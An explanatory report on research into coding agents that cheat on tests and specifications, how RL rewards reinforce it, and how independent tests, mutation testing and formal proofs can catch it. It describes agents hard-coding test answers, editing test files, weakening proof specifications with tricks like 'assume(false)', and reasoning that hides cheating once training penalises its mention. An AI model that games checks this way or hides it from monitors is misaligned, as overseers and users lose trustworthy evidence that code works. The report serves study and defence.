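If a team can't block every shortcut, it needs to detect the ones that agents take. Gabor and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each agent could edit everything in its folder, which contained the problem, the visible tests and the script that ran them. The researchers held out up to 30% of the tests, checked whether the agent had edited or deleted the test files, and asked language models to judge each finished solution. They then reviewed the flagged cases themselves.

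On the 145 problems with clear requirements, blatant cheating was rare. Codex with GPT-5 stored test answers in its code once, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did so three times, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro never did, though it once changed the test script. On the nine problems whose tests rejected some correct answers, Codex stored answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Claude Code also often wrote partial solutions that worked for many inputs without solving the general problem. Gabor and colleagues counted these separately because they could be an honest best effort.

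On the clear problems, two of the judges, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude Sonnet, made no known mistakes, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate solution. There were only 12 true cases across all the problems, and a person reviewed few of the unflagged solutions, so the judges may have missed some cases.

The held-out tests did little to help identify cheating. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test, and only seven of these involved cheating. The others were partial solutions, correct but slow programs, and one program that missed an edge case. Three of Claude's partial solutions passed every held-out test. Two of Claude's three attempts to store answers on clear problems failed the visible tests, so comparing visible and held-out results would not have revealed them.

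Held-out tests were much more informative in SpecBench, where they combined features that the visible tests checked one at a time. EvilGenie's held-out tests were a random sample of the same suite as the visible ones, so a partial solution that passes the visible tests may well pass the held-out ones too. Honest but unfinished work can also fail SpecBench's held-out tests, though a judge looking for cheating would rightly clear it.

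Judges also miss more cheating in larger programs. A contest solution is usually one short file, whereas a judge can easily miss a special case in a large project. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude judges detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. Some agents had described their changes as necessary for "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted the explanation.

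### Do newer models cheat less?

Most of these rates are for models from 2025. Gabor and colleagues later added newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, and found that cheating fell over successive Anthropic reasoning models. They caution that a fixed set of problems gets easier for better models, so newer models may now cheat on harder tasks instead. They also compared their results with Anthropic's own figures, which show a similar fall. On a private set of coding tasks that invite cheating, Anthropic's classifier flagged 14% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs and 1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

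In Cursor's audit, by contrast, Opus 4.8 gained much more from open access than Opus 4.6 did. Newer Claude models may memorize fewer answers to contest problems but be better at finding published ones.

Cheating rates also vary widely among recent models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ranks 20 of them by how often they take shortcuts in everyday tasks. According to *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*, the rate was 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates may not carry over to coding against tests, but a gap this large makes it hard to argue that cheating simply increases with ability.

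### How a test reward can teach shortcuts

The differences between models could come from how developers train them. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. For code, the reward is often 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and training strengthens or weakens attempt $i$ in proportion to

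$$r_i - \bar{r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the group.

Suppose a model tries a hard problem eight times. Seven honest attempts fail, and one passes because it special-cases the tests. The average reward is 1/8, so training strengthens the cheating attempt by 7/8 and weakens each honest one by 1/8. If an honest attempt had also passed, it would have received the same reward as the cheating one. A reward based only on the test result therefore doesn't favor Program A, the correct median function, over Program B, the lookup table.

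Training can strengthen cheating only if the environment allows a shortcut and the model sometimes tries it. If the model doesn't cheat in any of its eight attempts, training has no cheating to reinforce.

### Evidence from comparing models

Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), while R1-Zero learned only through reinforcement learning (RL). V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four kinds of task. OpenAI's models show the same pattern, from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, which had much more RL.

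Thaman describes the DeepSeek comparison as observational, because the two models differ in all of their later training. R1-Zero may cheat more because of its RL, or because it never had V3's good examples. RL doesn't always lead to cheating. Thaman lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 as trained with RL, and neither took any shortcuts on the standard tasks.

The lowest rates also need some caution. Thaman describes fewer than 100 scored results per model for each kind of task, so a single shortcut would give a rate above 1%. V3's rates for the four kinds are all lower, between 0.4% and 0.8%, so they are presumably weighted averages of some sort. The gap between 0.6% and 13.9% is too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

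*Why do models task game* reports that models which cheat more as agents also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a command-line tool that doesn't exist. This correlation might reflect a general tendency in the model, or just its developer's priorities.

### Evidence from controlled training

To find out whether training causes cheating, researchers have to train the same model in different ways. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic puzzle. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 3, 5 and 7 to make 26 (3 × 7 + 5). It can edit both the puzzle file and the test file, and its reward depends mainly on whether the test passes. A separate check, not used in training, shows whether it solved the original puzzle.

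Khalifa and colleagues first applied RL directly to eight small open models. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle. For the next experiment, they collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini for supervised fine-tuning and kept every one that passed the test, which is common practice. About 1.2% of the 15,599 they kept were cheats, since a filter that relies on the test can't remove programs that fool the test.

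The results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separate the effects of the examples and the RL:

| Training before RL | Cheating after RL |
|---|---|
| No extra examples | Did not learn to cheat |
| o4-mini's examples, 1.2% of them cheats | 96% |
| The same examples without the cheats | Near zero |

After learning from the contaminated examples, the model still almost never cheated, but RL then raised the rate to 96%. Neither the RL nor the few bad examples had this effect alone, which fits the account that rewards strengthen behaviour a model already tries. With the cheats removed, the model solved about 78% of the puzzles after the same RL.

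Khalifa and colleagues also trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Every model learned the trick more slowly from the 5% sets, and two of them ended up cheating less. Llama 3.1 8B, however, hardly cheated even after training on the contaminated examples.

The cheating carried over to other programming problems. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions that involved cheating rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. The models had learned to tamper with files in the puzzle, but on HumanEval they copied answers from the visible tests, so they seem to have learned something more general than one way to cheat. A small language model judged these cases, and its agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial.

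These experiments used only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. The results show that RL with a flawed test can teach a model to cheat, but not how much of the cheating by commercial agents comes from such training.

### Training against shortcuts

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on the model that had learned from contaminated examples. Telling it during training not to tamper with the test quickly suppressed cheating, but the model also solved fewer puzzles, and none under the stricter wording. Reducing the reward for detected tampering kept cheating below 20% while the model continued to improve at the puzzle. Removing the contaminated examples beforehand worked best. This requires a reliable check of every example, but only once, whereas the penalty requires a detector throughout training. The detector was easy to build here because any cheat had to change a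 file.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes another remedy for cheating on the same puzzle. The model earned an extra reward when its solutions resembled human ones, as judged by a second model trained to recognise human solutions. This largely prevented cheating, even though 10% of the human solutions were cheats. The model also solved nearly as many puzzles as one trained on the true result.

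Production training uses far more varied tasks, and someone has to find the loopholes in each. Anthropic writes that reducing reward hacking in RL "becomes harder as models advance", and that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour.

### Does cheating on tests lead to worse behaviour?

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's real coding environments then misbehaved in unrelated ways. According to Khalifa and colleagues' summary, the models pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code for safety research. MacDiarmid's team had first taught the models about the cheats, either in the prompt or through invented documents, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would find them on its own.

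Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. When the prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most training settings. When the models were told about the cheats only through about 70,000 invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did.

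Golechha and colleagues also trained models with the same RL in environments without the loopholes. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more after learning to cheat than after this clean training. The smaller Olmo model had the highest rate of misbehaviour in the document experiment, at 12.8% averaged over several evaluations, but clean training had also made it misbehave slightly more. One evaluation, Frame Colleague, accounted for most of the increase. In another experiment, which combined the documents with the prompt, the larger GPT-OSS model misbehaved less than before.

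Controlled experiments provide good evidence that RL can teach a model to exploit a known loophole. The evidence is mixed on whether this makes the model misbehave in other situations. Anthropic's result may depend on its models or training methods, which outsiders can't reproduce.

### Training on the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal a shortcut. In Thaman's study, agents with visible reasoning openly justified 72% of their exploits, often as a sensible way to save time. Penalising such passages during training may seem natural.

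Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on the risks of training directly on a model's written reasoning. Google analysed a small training run that did this and was not part of any released model. During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of cheats also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned cheats roughly quadrupled.

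In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the training process, mentions of cheating stayed about the same. This makes it likely that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions in the first run, though Google compared only two runs. The quoted passage doesn't give the amount of cheating in the second run, so we can't tell from it whether the pressure also affected how much cheating occurred. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning in the first run would have thought cheating was declining.

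## Can agents write the tests and specifications themselves?

An agent can produce misleading tests without cheating. If it takes "log users out after 30 minutes" to mean 30 minutes after login, when the requester meant 30 minutes without activity, its specification, code and tests will all agree, but the website will log users out even if they're halfway through a long form.

Mistakes in code also carry over into tests written after it. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, tests that models wrote from the task description alone caught 25% of faults on average, compared with about 14% for tests written after faulty code. Giving a model both the description and the faulty code was hardly better than giving it the code alone. Asking for step-by-step reasoning produced more tests, but they still caught fewer faults than tests written from the description alone.

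The tests written from the description often ran the faulty behaviour less frequently than the other tests did, but caught it more frequently, so the difference seems to lie in the tests' expected values. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) supports this interpretation, reporting that only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the fixed version.

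### Do the checks follow the requirement or the code?

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from ImpossibleBench's, examined this more closely in *SpecGuardBench*. They took 30 features from 13 open-source Python projects and had Claude Opus 5 split each feature's specification into single requirements, which gave 291 tasks. One requirement, from the astronomy library astropy, is that a function must raise a `TypeError` if its input isn't `None`, a string or a `Cosmology` object.

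For each requirement, Opus 5 also wrote a program that violates it but passes the project's existing tests. In the astropy case, that program accepts numbers. A second model confirmed each violation. People reviewed 50 of the tasks and agreed with the models' decisions on 98% of them.

The agent gets the requirement, the project and a reference implementation. It writes checks for the requirement and inputs to run them on. The benchmark counts the checks as faithful if they reject the violating program and accept the correct program and some valid alternatives, which differ from the correct program only in ways the requirement allows.

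| Agent and model | Rejected the violating program | Rejected a valid program | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

If a study counted only detected violations, these agents would score 11 to 22 points higher than they do on faithfulness, and GPT-5.6 Sol would rank clearly first.

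Poor inputs explain only a minority of the failures. When the researchers supplied inputs known to expose a violation, the checks by Opus 5 and DeepSeek caught only roughly a quarter of the violations they had missed before, while those by GPT-5.6 Sol caught about two thirds.

The researchers attribute this to agents copying what the reference does, including details that the requirement doesn't mention. To test this explanation, they repeated 100 of the tasks with the violating program as the reference. They again told the agents to follow the requirement and not to assume that the reference was right.

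| Model | Rejected the violating program | Rejected the correct program | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% → 78% | 4% → 29% | 65% → 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% → 33% | 4% → 31% | 52% → 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% → 67% | 15% → 41% | 52% → 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75% → 44% | 0% → 12% | 68% → 39% |

When their own checks rejected the reference, Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 mostly decided that the checks were wrong, so they often accepted the violation. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek mostly decided that the reference was wrong. They caught nearly as many violations as before, but their checks included extra requirements that the correct program didn't meet.

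This second experiment is the stronger evidence, because each valid alternative in the first one meets the requirement being tested but breaks a neighbouring one. A check that rejects such a program goes beyond its own requirement, but a requester who wants both requirements met would not be harmed. In the second experiment, three of the four agents rejected the fully correct program on at most 4% of the 100 tasks when the reference was correct. All four rejected it far more often when the reference was wrong, which would be a serious problem for anyone who asks an agent to test code that may contain bugs.

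### A check that demands too much

One of the password-reset requirements said that if no account has the address a visitor enters, the site sends nothing and shows the same message as for an existing account. Suppose the reference shows "Check your inbox for a link." in both cases. Here are two possible checks, in which `ask_for_reset` returns the message that the visitor sees:

```python
# Copies the reference
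def check_copied(site, known, unknown):
    assert site.ask_for_reset(unknown) == "Check your inbox for a link."

# Follows the requirement
def check_requirement(site, known, unknown):
    before = site.emails_sent
    reply = site.ask_for_reset(unknown)
    assert site.emails_sent == before
    assert reply == site.ask_for_reset(known)
```

The first check rejects any site that words the message differently, though the requirement doesn't specify the wording. It also accepts a site that shows this sentence for unknown addresses and "Welcome back!" for known ones, which lets strangers find out who has an account. If the reference had wrongly used "No account has that address", an agent that copied it would have written a check that accepts a site with this leak and rejects every correct site.

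The second check compares two runs, so it works with any wording. But it would reject a site whose message repeats the address the visitor typed, because the two replies would differ. Whoever wrote the requirement would probably allow that, but more careful coding can't settle whether "the same message" permits it.

### Conditions for independent evidence

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April propose rules for separating the agent that builds a program from the agent that verifies it:

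- The builder's own tests never count as sufficient evidence for a release.
- The builder never sees the verifier's tests. It gets only examples of inputs on which the program fails.
- The verifier writes its first tests from the specification, before it sees the code. It can then read the code and add more.
- The verifier reports faults but doesn't repair them, since repairing would make it a second builder.
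- The final report lists what remains unverified for each requirement, and a person decides whether to release the program.

The builder also shouldn't be able to start, configure or stop the verifier, and the verifier's objective shouldn't depend on the builder's success. Before any code is written, a person approves a "verification contract" that states what the verifier must show. If the requirement is that users can read only their own documents, the verifier might have to show that no request by one user returns another's document, including through search or export. The contract might also include an open question, such as whether an administrator may read everything.

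Their experiment tested only part of this. It had no contracts or final reports, but it did compare sources of tests on the 46 faults planted in three small services:

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| A fresh agent with the specification only | 90.6% |
| A fresh agent with the specification and the code | 93.7% |
| A fresh agent with the specification first, then the code | 95.4% |
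| The same, with another provider's model | 85.1% |

The builder's programs were all correct, so its problem was incomplete testing. For example, it wrote a payment service that uses a key to recognise a repeated request and avoid charging twice. It correctly tied each key to a user but never tested this, so its tests missed a planted fault that tied the key to a login session instead.

Seeing the code didn't hurt the fresh agent here, although it did in *On the risk of coding before testing*, probably because this code was correct and couldn't mislead it. The agent that saw the code also got examples of faults that its first tests had missed. In practice nobody knows beforehand whether the code is correct, which is a good argument for writing the first tests without seeing it.

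The differences in the table come from few faults. The builder and the best verifier had different results on only 12 of the 46, and the verifier did better on 11 of those.

### Does a second agent catch what the first one missed?

Two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults will both miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but nearly 20% if they have the same blind spots. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an agent and a reviewer from the same model family are closer to having the same blind spots, because they share training data and rewards. Without a separate specification, the reviewer can also only compare the code with itself.

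In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave reviewers a description of the change as well, and most still did badly. Ten models, which could write and run tests, reviewed pairs of implementations of the same request, one correct and one wrong, without knowing who had written them. On average they judged 53% of the implementations correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted 77% of the wrong code. GPT-6 Astra rejected about 60% of the wrong code, but also 58% of the correct code.

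These were hard cases, because in each one an agent had already tested the incorrect code and reported it finished. Some of the code judged incorrect may have missed a poorly described requirement, since models wrote the descriptions from the hidden tests and no person has reviewed them yet. Even so, a team that relies on one agent to approve another's work would let many such mistakes through or reject a lot of good code.

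The choice of reviewer did matter for OpenAI's models, which accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of other models'. For most other reviewers, the difference was small. In Sion and April's experiment, the other provider's model did worse than a fresh copy of the builder's model, but they tested only one pair of models, so the result may just reflect the models' abilities. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models' failures overlap less, though only on short tasks with clear specifications.

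As a precaution, a fresh context therefore has more evidence behind it than a different model, which is worth adding mainly if it is at least as good as the builder.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite catches mistakes. A tool or a model makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the suite on all of them. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test.

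For *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) took 165 of ProgramBench's programs and planted an average of 74 faults in each. Every fault breaks one requirement of a detailed written specification. Agents saw only the specification and were asked to write a complete test suite from it. In a separate run, they wrote the program itself from the same specification.

| Model | Planted faults caught | Tests that accept the correct program | Reference tests passed by the model's own program |
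|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |

Two cheaper models did worse on all three measures. The agents could write most of each program, so they evidently understood the specifications, but their tests left large gaps. In one specification, a search command accepts several files, and the planted fault makes it ignore the second. Opus 5 tested the command with two files and caught the fault. GPT-5.6 Sol always used one file and missed it. Letting Sol run the correct program while it wrote tests raised its score only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so unclear requirements did not explain its low score.

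Combining suites from several models helped a little. The suites from Opus 5, Gemini and Sol together caught 59% of the faults, compared with 54% for Opus 5's alone by the same count.

The researchers deliberately refined the faults to be narrow, and 73% of them cause exactly one reference test to fail, so these scores don't mean that agents' tests would miss half of all real bugs. Sion and April's builder caught 85% of the faults in much smaller services.

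A test suite can reject a correct program even when most of its tests are valid. If each of 20 tests has a 95% chance of being valid, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole suite accepts a correct program is $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$. Cuadron and Gupta found similarly low acceptance rates when four models wrote test suites from descriptions alone, with only 30% to 56% of the suites accepting the correct human code.

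Teams can also improve a suite by showing the agent which planted faults its tests missed. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) alternates between one agent that writes tests and another that plants new faults, and reports that this caught more real defects than earlier methods. In 33 of TestSuiteBench's 165 tasks, Opus 5 made its own copies of the code with planted faults without being asked.

Mutation testing has a weakness when there is no correct program to start from. Program C returns 3 as the median of 1, 2, 3, 4, and an agent that copied this behaviour would write a test that expects 3. If a mutant returned 2.5, the correct median, the test would fail and the mutation score would rise, even though the mutant had fixed the error. Mutation testing shows that tests detect changes, but a person or an independent source still has to confirm that the original behaviour was right. Coverage, the share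 of the code that the tests run, has the same problem. According to *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), higher coverage of buggy code is weak evidence that the tests will catch the bug.

### Can agents write good properties?

Property-based tests might help with the missing combinations, because the testing library generates the inputs. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing bugs that ordinary random inputs rarely trigger. The agent had to work out from the documentation which properties should always hold, then write tests for them with the Hypothesis library.

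Eight models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 finding the most. Claude Opus 4.8, added later, found 81.2%. When given an open-ended request for a failing test, Opus 4.8 found only 39.3%, because it usually stopped after exposing one bug. Most of the improvement came from telling it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole specification. Advice on what kinds of property to look for helped some weaker models but added almost nothing for Opus 4.8.

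The two kinds of test also failed for different reasons. In a sample of failures under the open-ended request, 59% of the tests had a wrong expected value. With property-based tests, most failures came from the inputs. Some generators used too narrow a range, and others explicitly discarded the inputs that would have exposed the bug. For example, a test of a median function might discard every list of even length.

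Combining property-based tests with the open-ended request caught more bugs than either did alone. Sonnet 4.6 reliably found 86.8% of the bugs with property-based tests, and 95.1% when Jing and colleagues added the same model's results from the open-ended request.

SpecGuardBench points out that PBT-Bench is lenient in one respect. A bug counts as found if a test fails on the buggy library and passes on the repaired one, so a test can copy details of the repaired library and still get credit. The 83.4% therefore measures detection, and faithfulness may be lower.

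### Which decisions still need a person?

An agent can't find out from the code whether surprising behaviour is deliberate. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had Claude Opus 4.1 look for bugs in 100 Python packages. It found real bugs, including a NumPy function that could return negative samples from a distribution with only positive values. But it also reported that a date library's Easter function sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because of a difference between calendars, though they agreed it was confusing.

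Of 50 sampled reports, 56% were valid bugs. Among the 21 that scored highest on a list of criteria, 18 were valid, so a model can usefully sort the reports before a person reads them. Deciding whether a report was valid was hard even for people, and two researchers who rated the sample independently reached only fair agreement ($\kappa = 0.31$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

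A verifier can at least raise such questions early. Sion and April deliberately left five points of one specification open. When fresh copies of the builder's model wrote tests before seeing any code, they asked about two of these points in most runs. The builder and the other provider's model never asked about either. No agent asked whether administrators may read other people's documents, so someone who knows the organisation has to think of that question as well as answer it.

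When a program fails a test, people also have to decide which one is wrong. If Sion and April had let the best verifier's tests decide each release automatically, they would have blocked 14 of 15 correct programs. Much of this was because the researchers' software ran some tests incorrectly, and a builder agent's objection to the failures pointed to the problem. If those tests had run properly, the verifier would still have blocked eight correct programs, because one wrong test is enough to block a release, even though only about 1% of its tests were wrong.

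Someone who can't write tests can still help by trying the program and reporting what fails. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents series of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before. Without outside feedback, the final program passed all of its hidden tests in 51% of attempts. This rose to 59% when the agents got the message "verification failed" after each failed request and had one chance to repair the work. In tests with two models, telling the agent once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. Wrongly rejecting one correct result in ten lowered the success rate by at most two percentage points. But these messages came from hidden tests that checked every request, and a person who tries each feature for a few minutes will notice fewer of the failures.

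## Do formal specifications and proofs close the gap?

A test suite tries a program on a sample of inputs, whereas a proof covers every valid input. To get a proof, somebody writes the requirement as a logical formula, and a program called a verifier or proof checker confirms that the code satisfies it. The formula may still not match what the requester wanted.

Proofs used to take too much work for most software. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites seL4, a small operating system kernel whose verified version reportedly took more than 20 person-years. Agents can now write many smaller proofs within an hour.

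### Sorting a list

A formal specification of a function usually has a precondition, which states what must be true of the input, and a postcondition, which states what will then be true of the output. For a function that removes the element at position $k$ of a list, the precondition is that the list has a position $k$. If a caller breaks the precondition, the specification guarantees nothing about the result. Meyer's design by contract also uses preconditions and postconditions, but checks them only while the program runs.

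Sorting a list of whole numbers needs no precondition. Here is an attempt in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition. It requires the output `b` to be sorted, so the element at position `i` must not be larger than the one at any later position `j`. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list, which meets the postcondition because it has no elements that could be out of order. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) use this example to show that a valid proof can be worthless.

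A second postcondition rules the program out:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

This line requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input. A multiset records how often each value occurs, so the line also rejects a function that drops duplicates, which the sample test in the Hypothesis documentation accepts. For whole numbers, the two conditions together allow exactly one correct output for each input. But if customer records are sorted by surname, two customers called Smith could come out in either order, and the requester may want them to keep their original order.

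Neither condition limits running time or memory use. A program that tries every rearrangement until it finds a sorted one satisfies both. A list of 20 different numbers has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ rearrangements, so at a billion per second the program could take 77 years.

Agents sometimes give up speed for an easier proof. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) had agents write 43 multi-file projects in Lean, another language with a proof checker, and prove them correct. In five cases, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. The agents proved all 250 specifications this way, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithms. Speed therefore needs its own check. *AxDafny* (2026) describes one that compiles verified Dafny programs to Python and runs them on programming-contest tests with a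 time limit.

### How an agent works with a verifier

Dafny and the Rust verifier Verus leave most of the proof to an SMT solver, the kind of program Kiro uses to find conflicting requirements. The solver looks for a valid input on which the code would break its postcondition, and the verifier accepts the code if the solver proves that none exists.

Because a loop can run any number of times, the agent has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass. For a sort that inserts one element at a time into its output, the invariant could be that the output so far is in order and is a rearrangement of the elements already inserted. If the solver can't complete the proof, the agent can add intermediate facts or change the code. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *VERINA* that solvers behave like black boxes, which makes failed proofs hard to debug.

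In Lean, the agent writes the proof itself as a series of steps, and Lean can show what remains to be proved after each one. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) also gave their agents a tool for searching Lean's mathematics library for theorems.

The cycle is much like the one with tests. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), the model gets a specification with blanks for the code and the proof. A script checks its answer for known tricks and runs the verifier. If either check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, usually with a limit of five attempts in total.

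One of the tricks is `assume(false)`, which makes the verifier treat a false statement as true, so that anything can be proved. Another is to replace the postcondition with `true`. In Sosso and colleagues' early runs, the model Kimi K2.5 often edited parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove. *LiveFMBench* (2026) describes a model that had to prove that every element of an array was zero. The model changed the assertion to allow ones as well, and the verifier accepted the result. Preventing the agent from editing the specification stops this kind of tampering, just as making tests read-only does, but it doesn't help if the specification was weak to begin with.

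### Proofs have improved quickly

VERINA scores code, specifications and proofs separately on 189 small tasks in Lean. In 2025 OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model tested, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and a specification that matched the trusted one for 52.3%, but a valid proof for only 4.9%.

CLEVER has 161 tasks, also in Lean. To complete a task, a model must write a specification from a description and prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. It must then write the program and prove that the program meets the hidden specification. In the original tests, no model completed more than one task.

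Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark supplies the specification, and the model writes only the code and proof. It contains 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed the quality checks.

| Benchmark | What the model writes | 2025 result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Proof only | 4.9% of 189 tasks (o3) | 159 of 183 tasks (agent with Claude Opus 4.5) |
| CLEVER | Specification, code and proofs | 1 of 161 tasks | 59 of 161 tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) |
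| Vericoding, Dafny | Code and proof | 67.5% of 2,334 tasks (Claude Opus 4.1) | – |
| Vericoding, Verus | Code and proof | 30.9% of 2,166 tasks (GPT-5) | – |
| Vericoding, Lean | Code and proof | 17.9% of 2,361 tasks (GPT-5) | – |
| Vero | Code and proof | – | 27 of 43 projects (GPT-5.5) |

The 2026 results for VERINA and CLEVER come from Sosso and colleagues, who gave their agents more time and better tools than the models had in the original tests and left out six VERINA tasks that contained errors. Bursuc and colleagues also counted the tasks that at least one of nine models solved, which gives 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean. Those figures are from September 2025, and current models would probably do much better.

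Recent agents can also handle proofs from existing verification projects. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that agents without special tools solved 93 to 100 of 100 such tasks, with several attempts at each. Claude Code with Opus 5 solved all 100 under the benchmark's rules and 89 under stricter limits on what a proof may assume.

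Whole projects are harder. On Vero, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 of the 43 projects. The specifications it couldn't prove tended to depend on facts that must hold across the whole project. Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight projects and was often still writing proofs when its 90 minutes ran out.

### Errors in the trusted specifications

Sosso and colleagues' best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, wrote its own specification and proved that a program met it on 151 of the 157 feasible CLEVER tasks. The researchers counted a specification only if the agents judged it a fair reading of the task description, and they inspected those judgements themselves. The same agent completed at most 59 tasks by CLEVER's own criterion, and most of the difference came from CLEVER's hidden specifications.

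People had spent an average of 25 minutes writing each of these specifications, and others had spent 15 minutes reviewing it. The audit nevertheless found apparent errors in 80 of the 161, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Another 13 were sound, but the description allowed a different reading, and an agent that chose it failed.

In 48 of the 80, the author had expressed the logic incorrectly in Lean. The most common mistake was writing "and" instead of "if ... then". For example, if a function should return the smallest element of a list, the specification should be "if the list isn't empty, the result is its smallest element". The version "the list isn't empty, and the result is its smallest element" is false for an empty list, whatever the function returns, so no program can satisfy it.

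An agent that tries to prove a program correct against such a specification will at least get stuck, but a specification that is too weak won't block the proof. Claude proved programs correct against 13 of the 17 hidden specifications that an error had weakened, compared with 21 of the other 64 faulty tasks.

The equivalence test had a flaw too. It asks for a proof of

$$\forall f.\ \big(\forall x.\ P(f,x)\big) \leftrightarrow \big(\forall x.\ Q(f,x)\big)$$

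where $f$ is a program, $x$ an input, and $P$ and $Q$ the two specifications. In other words, exactly the same programs must satisfy both. If no program can satisfy either, this holds trivially, however different the two are. Claude proved two such vacuous equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring an example program that satisfies each one.

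### How can anyone judge a specification?

Comparing a specification with a trusted one works only if somebody has already written the trusted one, which is rare outside benchmarks. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) notes that even then, failing to prove the two equivalent doesn't show that they differ. VERINA therefore tries a proof first and falls back on tests.

The tests can check the specification directly, before any code exists. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, proposes this because no algorithm can confirm that a formula matches an intention that exists only in ordinary language. The method takes a correct input and output, alters the output, and sees whether the specification notices. For the input 3, 1, 2, the two versions of the sorting specification would give these results:

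| Output | Correct? | In order | In order and a rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| Empty list | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| 1, 2 | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2, 1, 3 | No | Rejects | Rejects |

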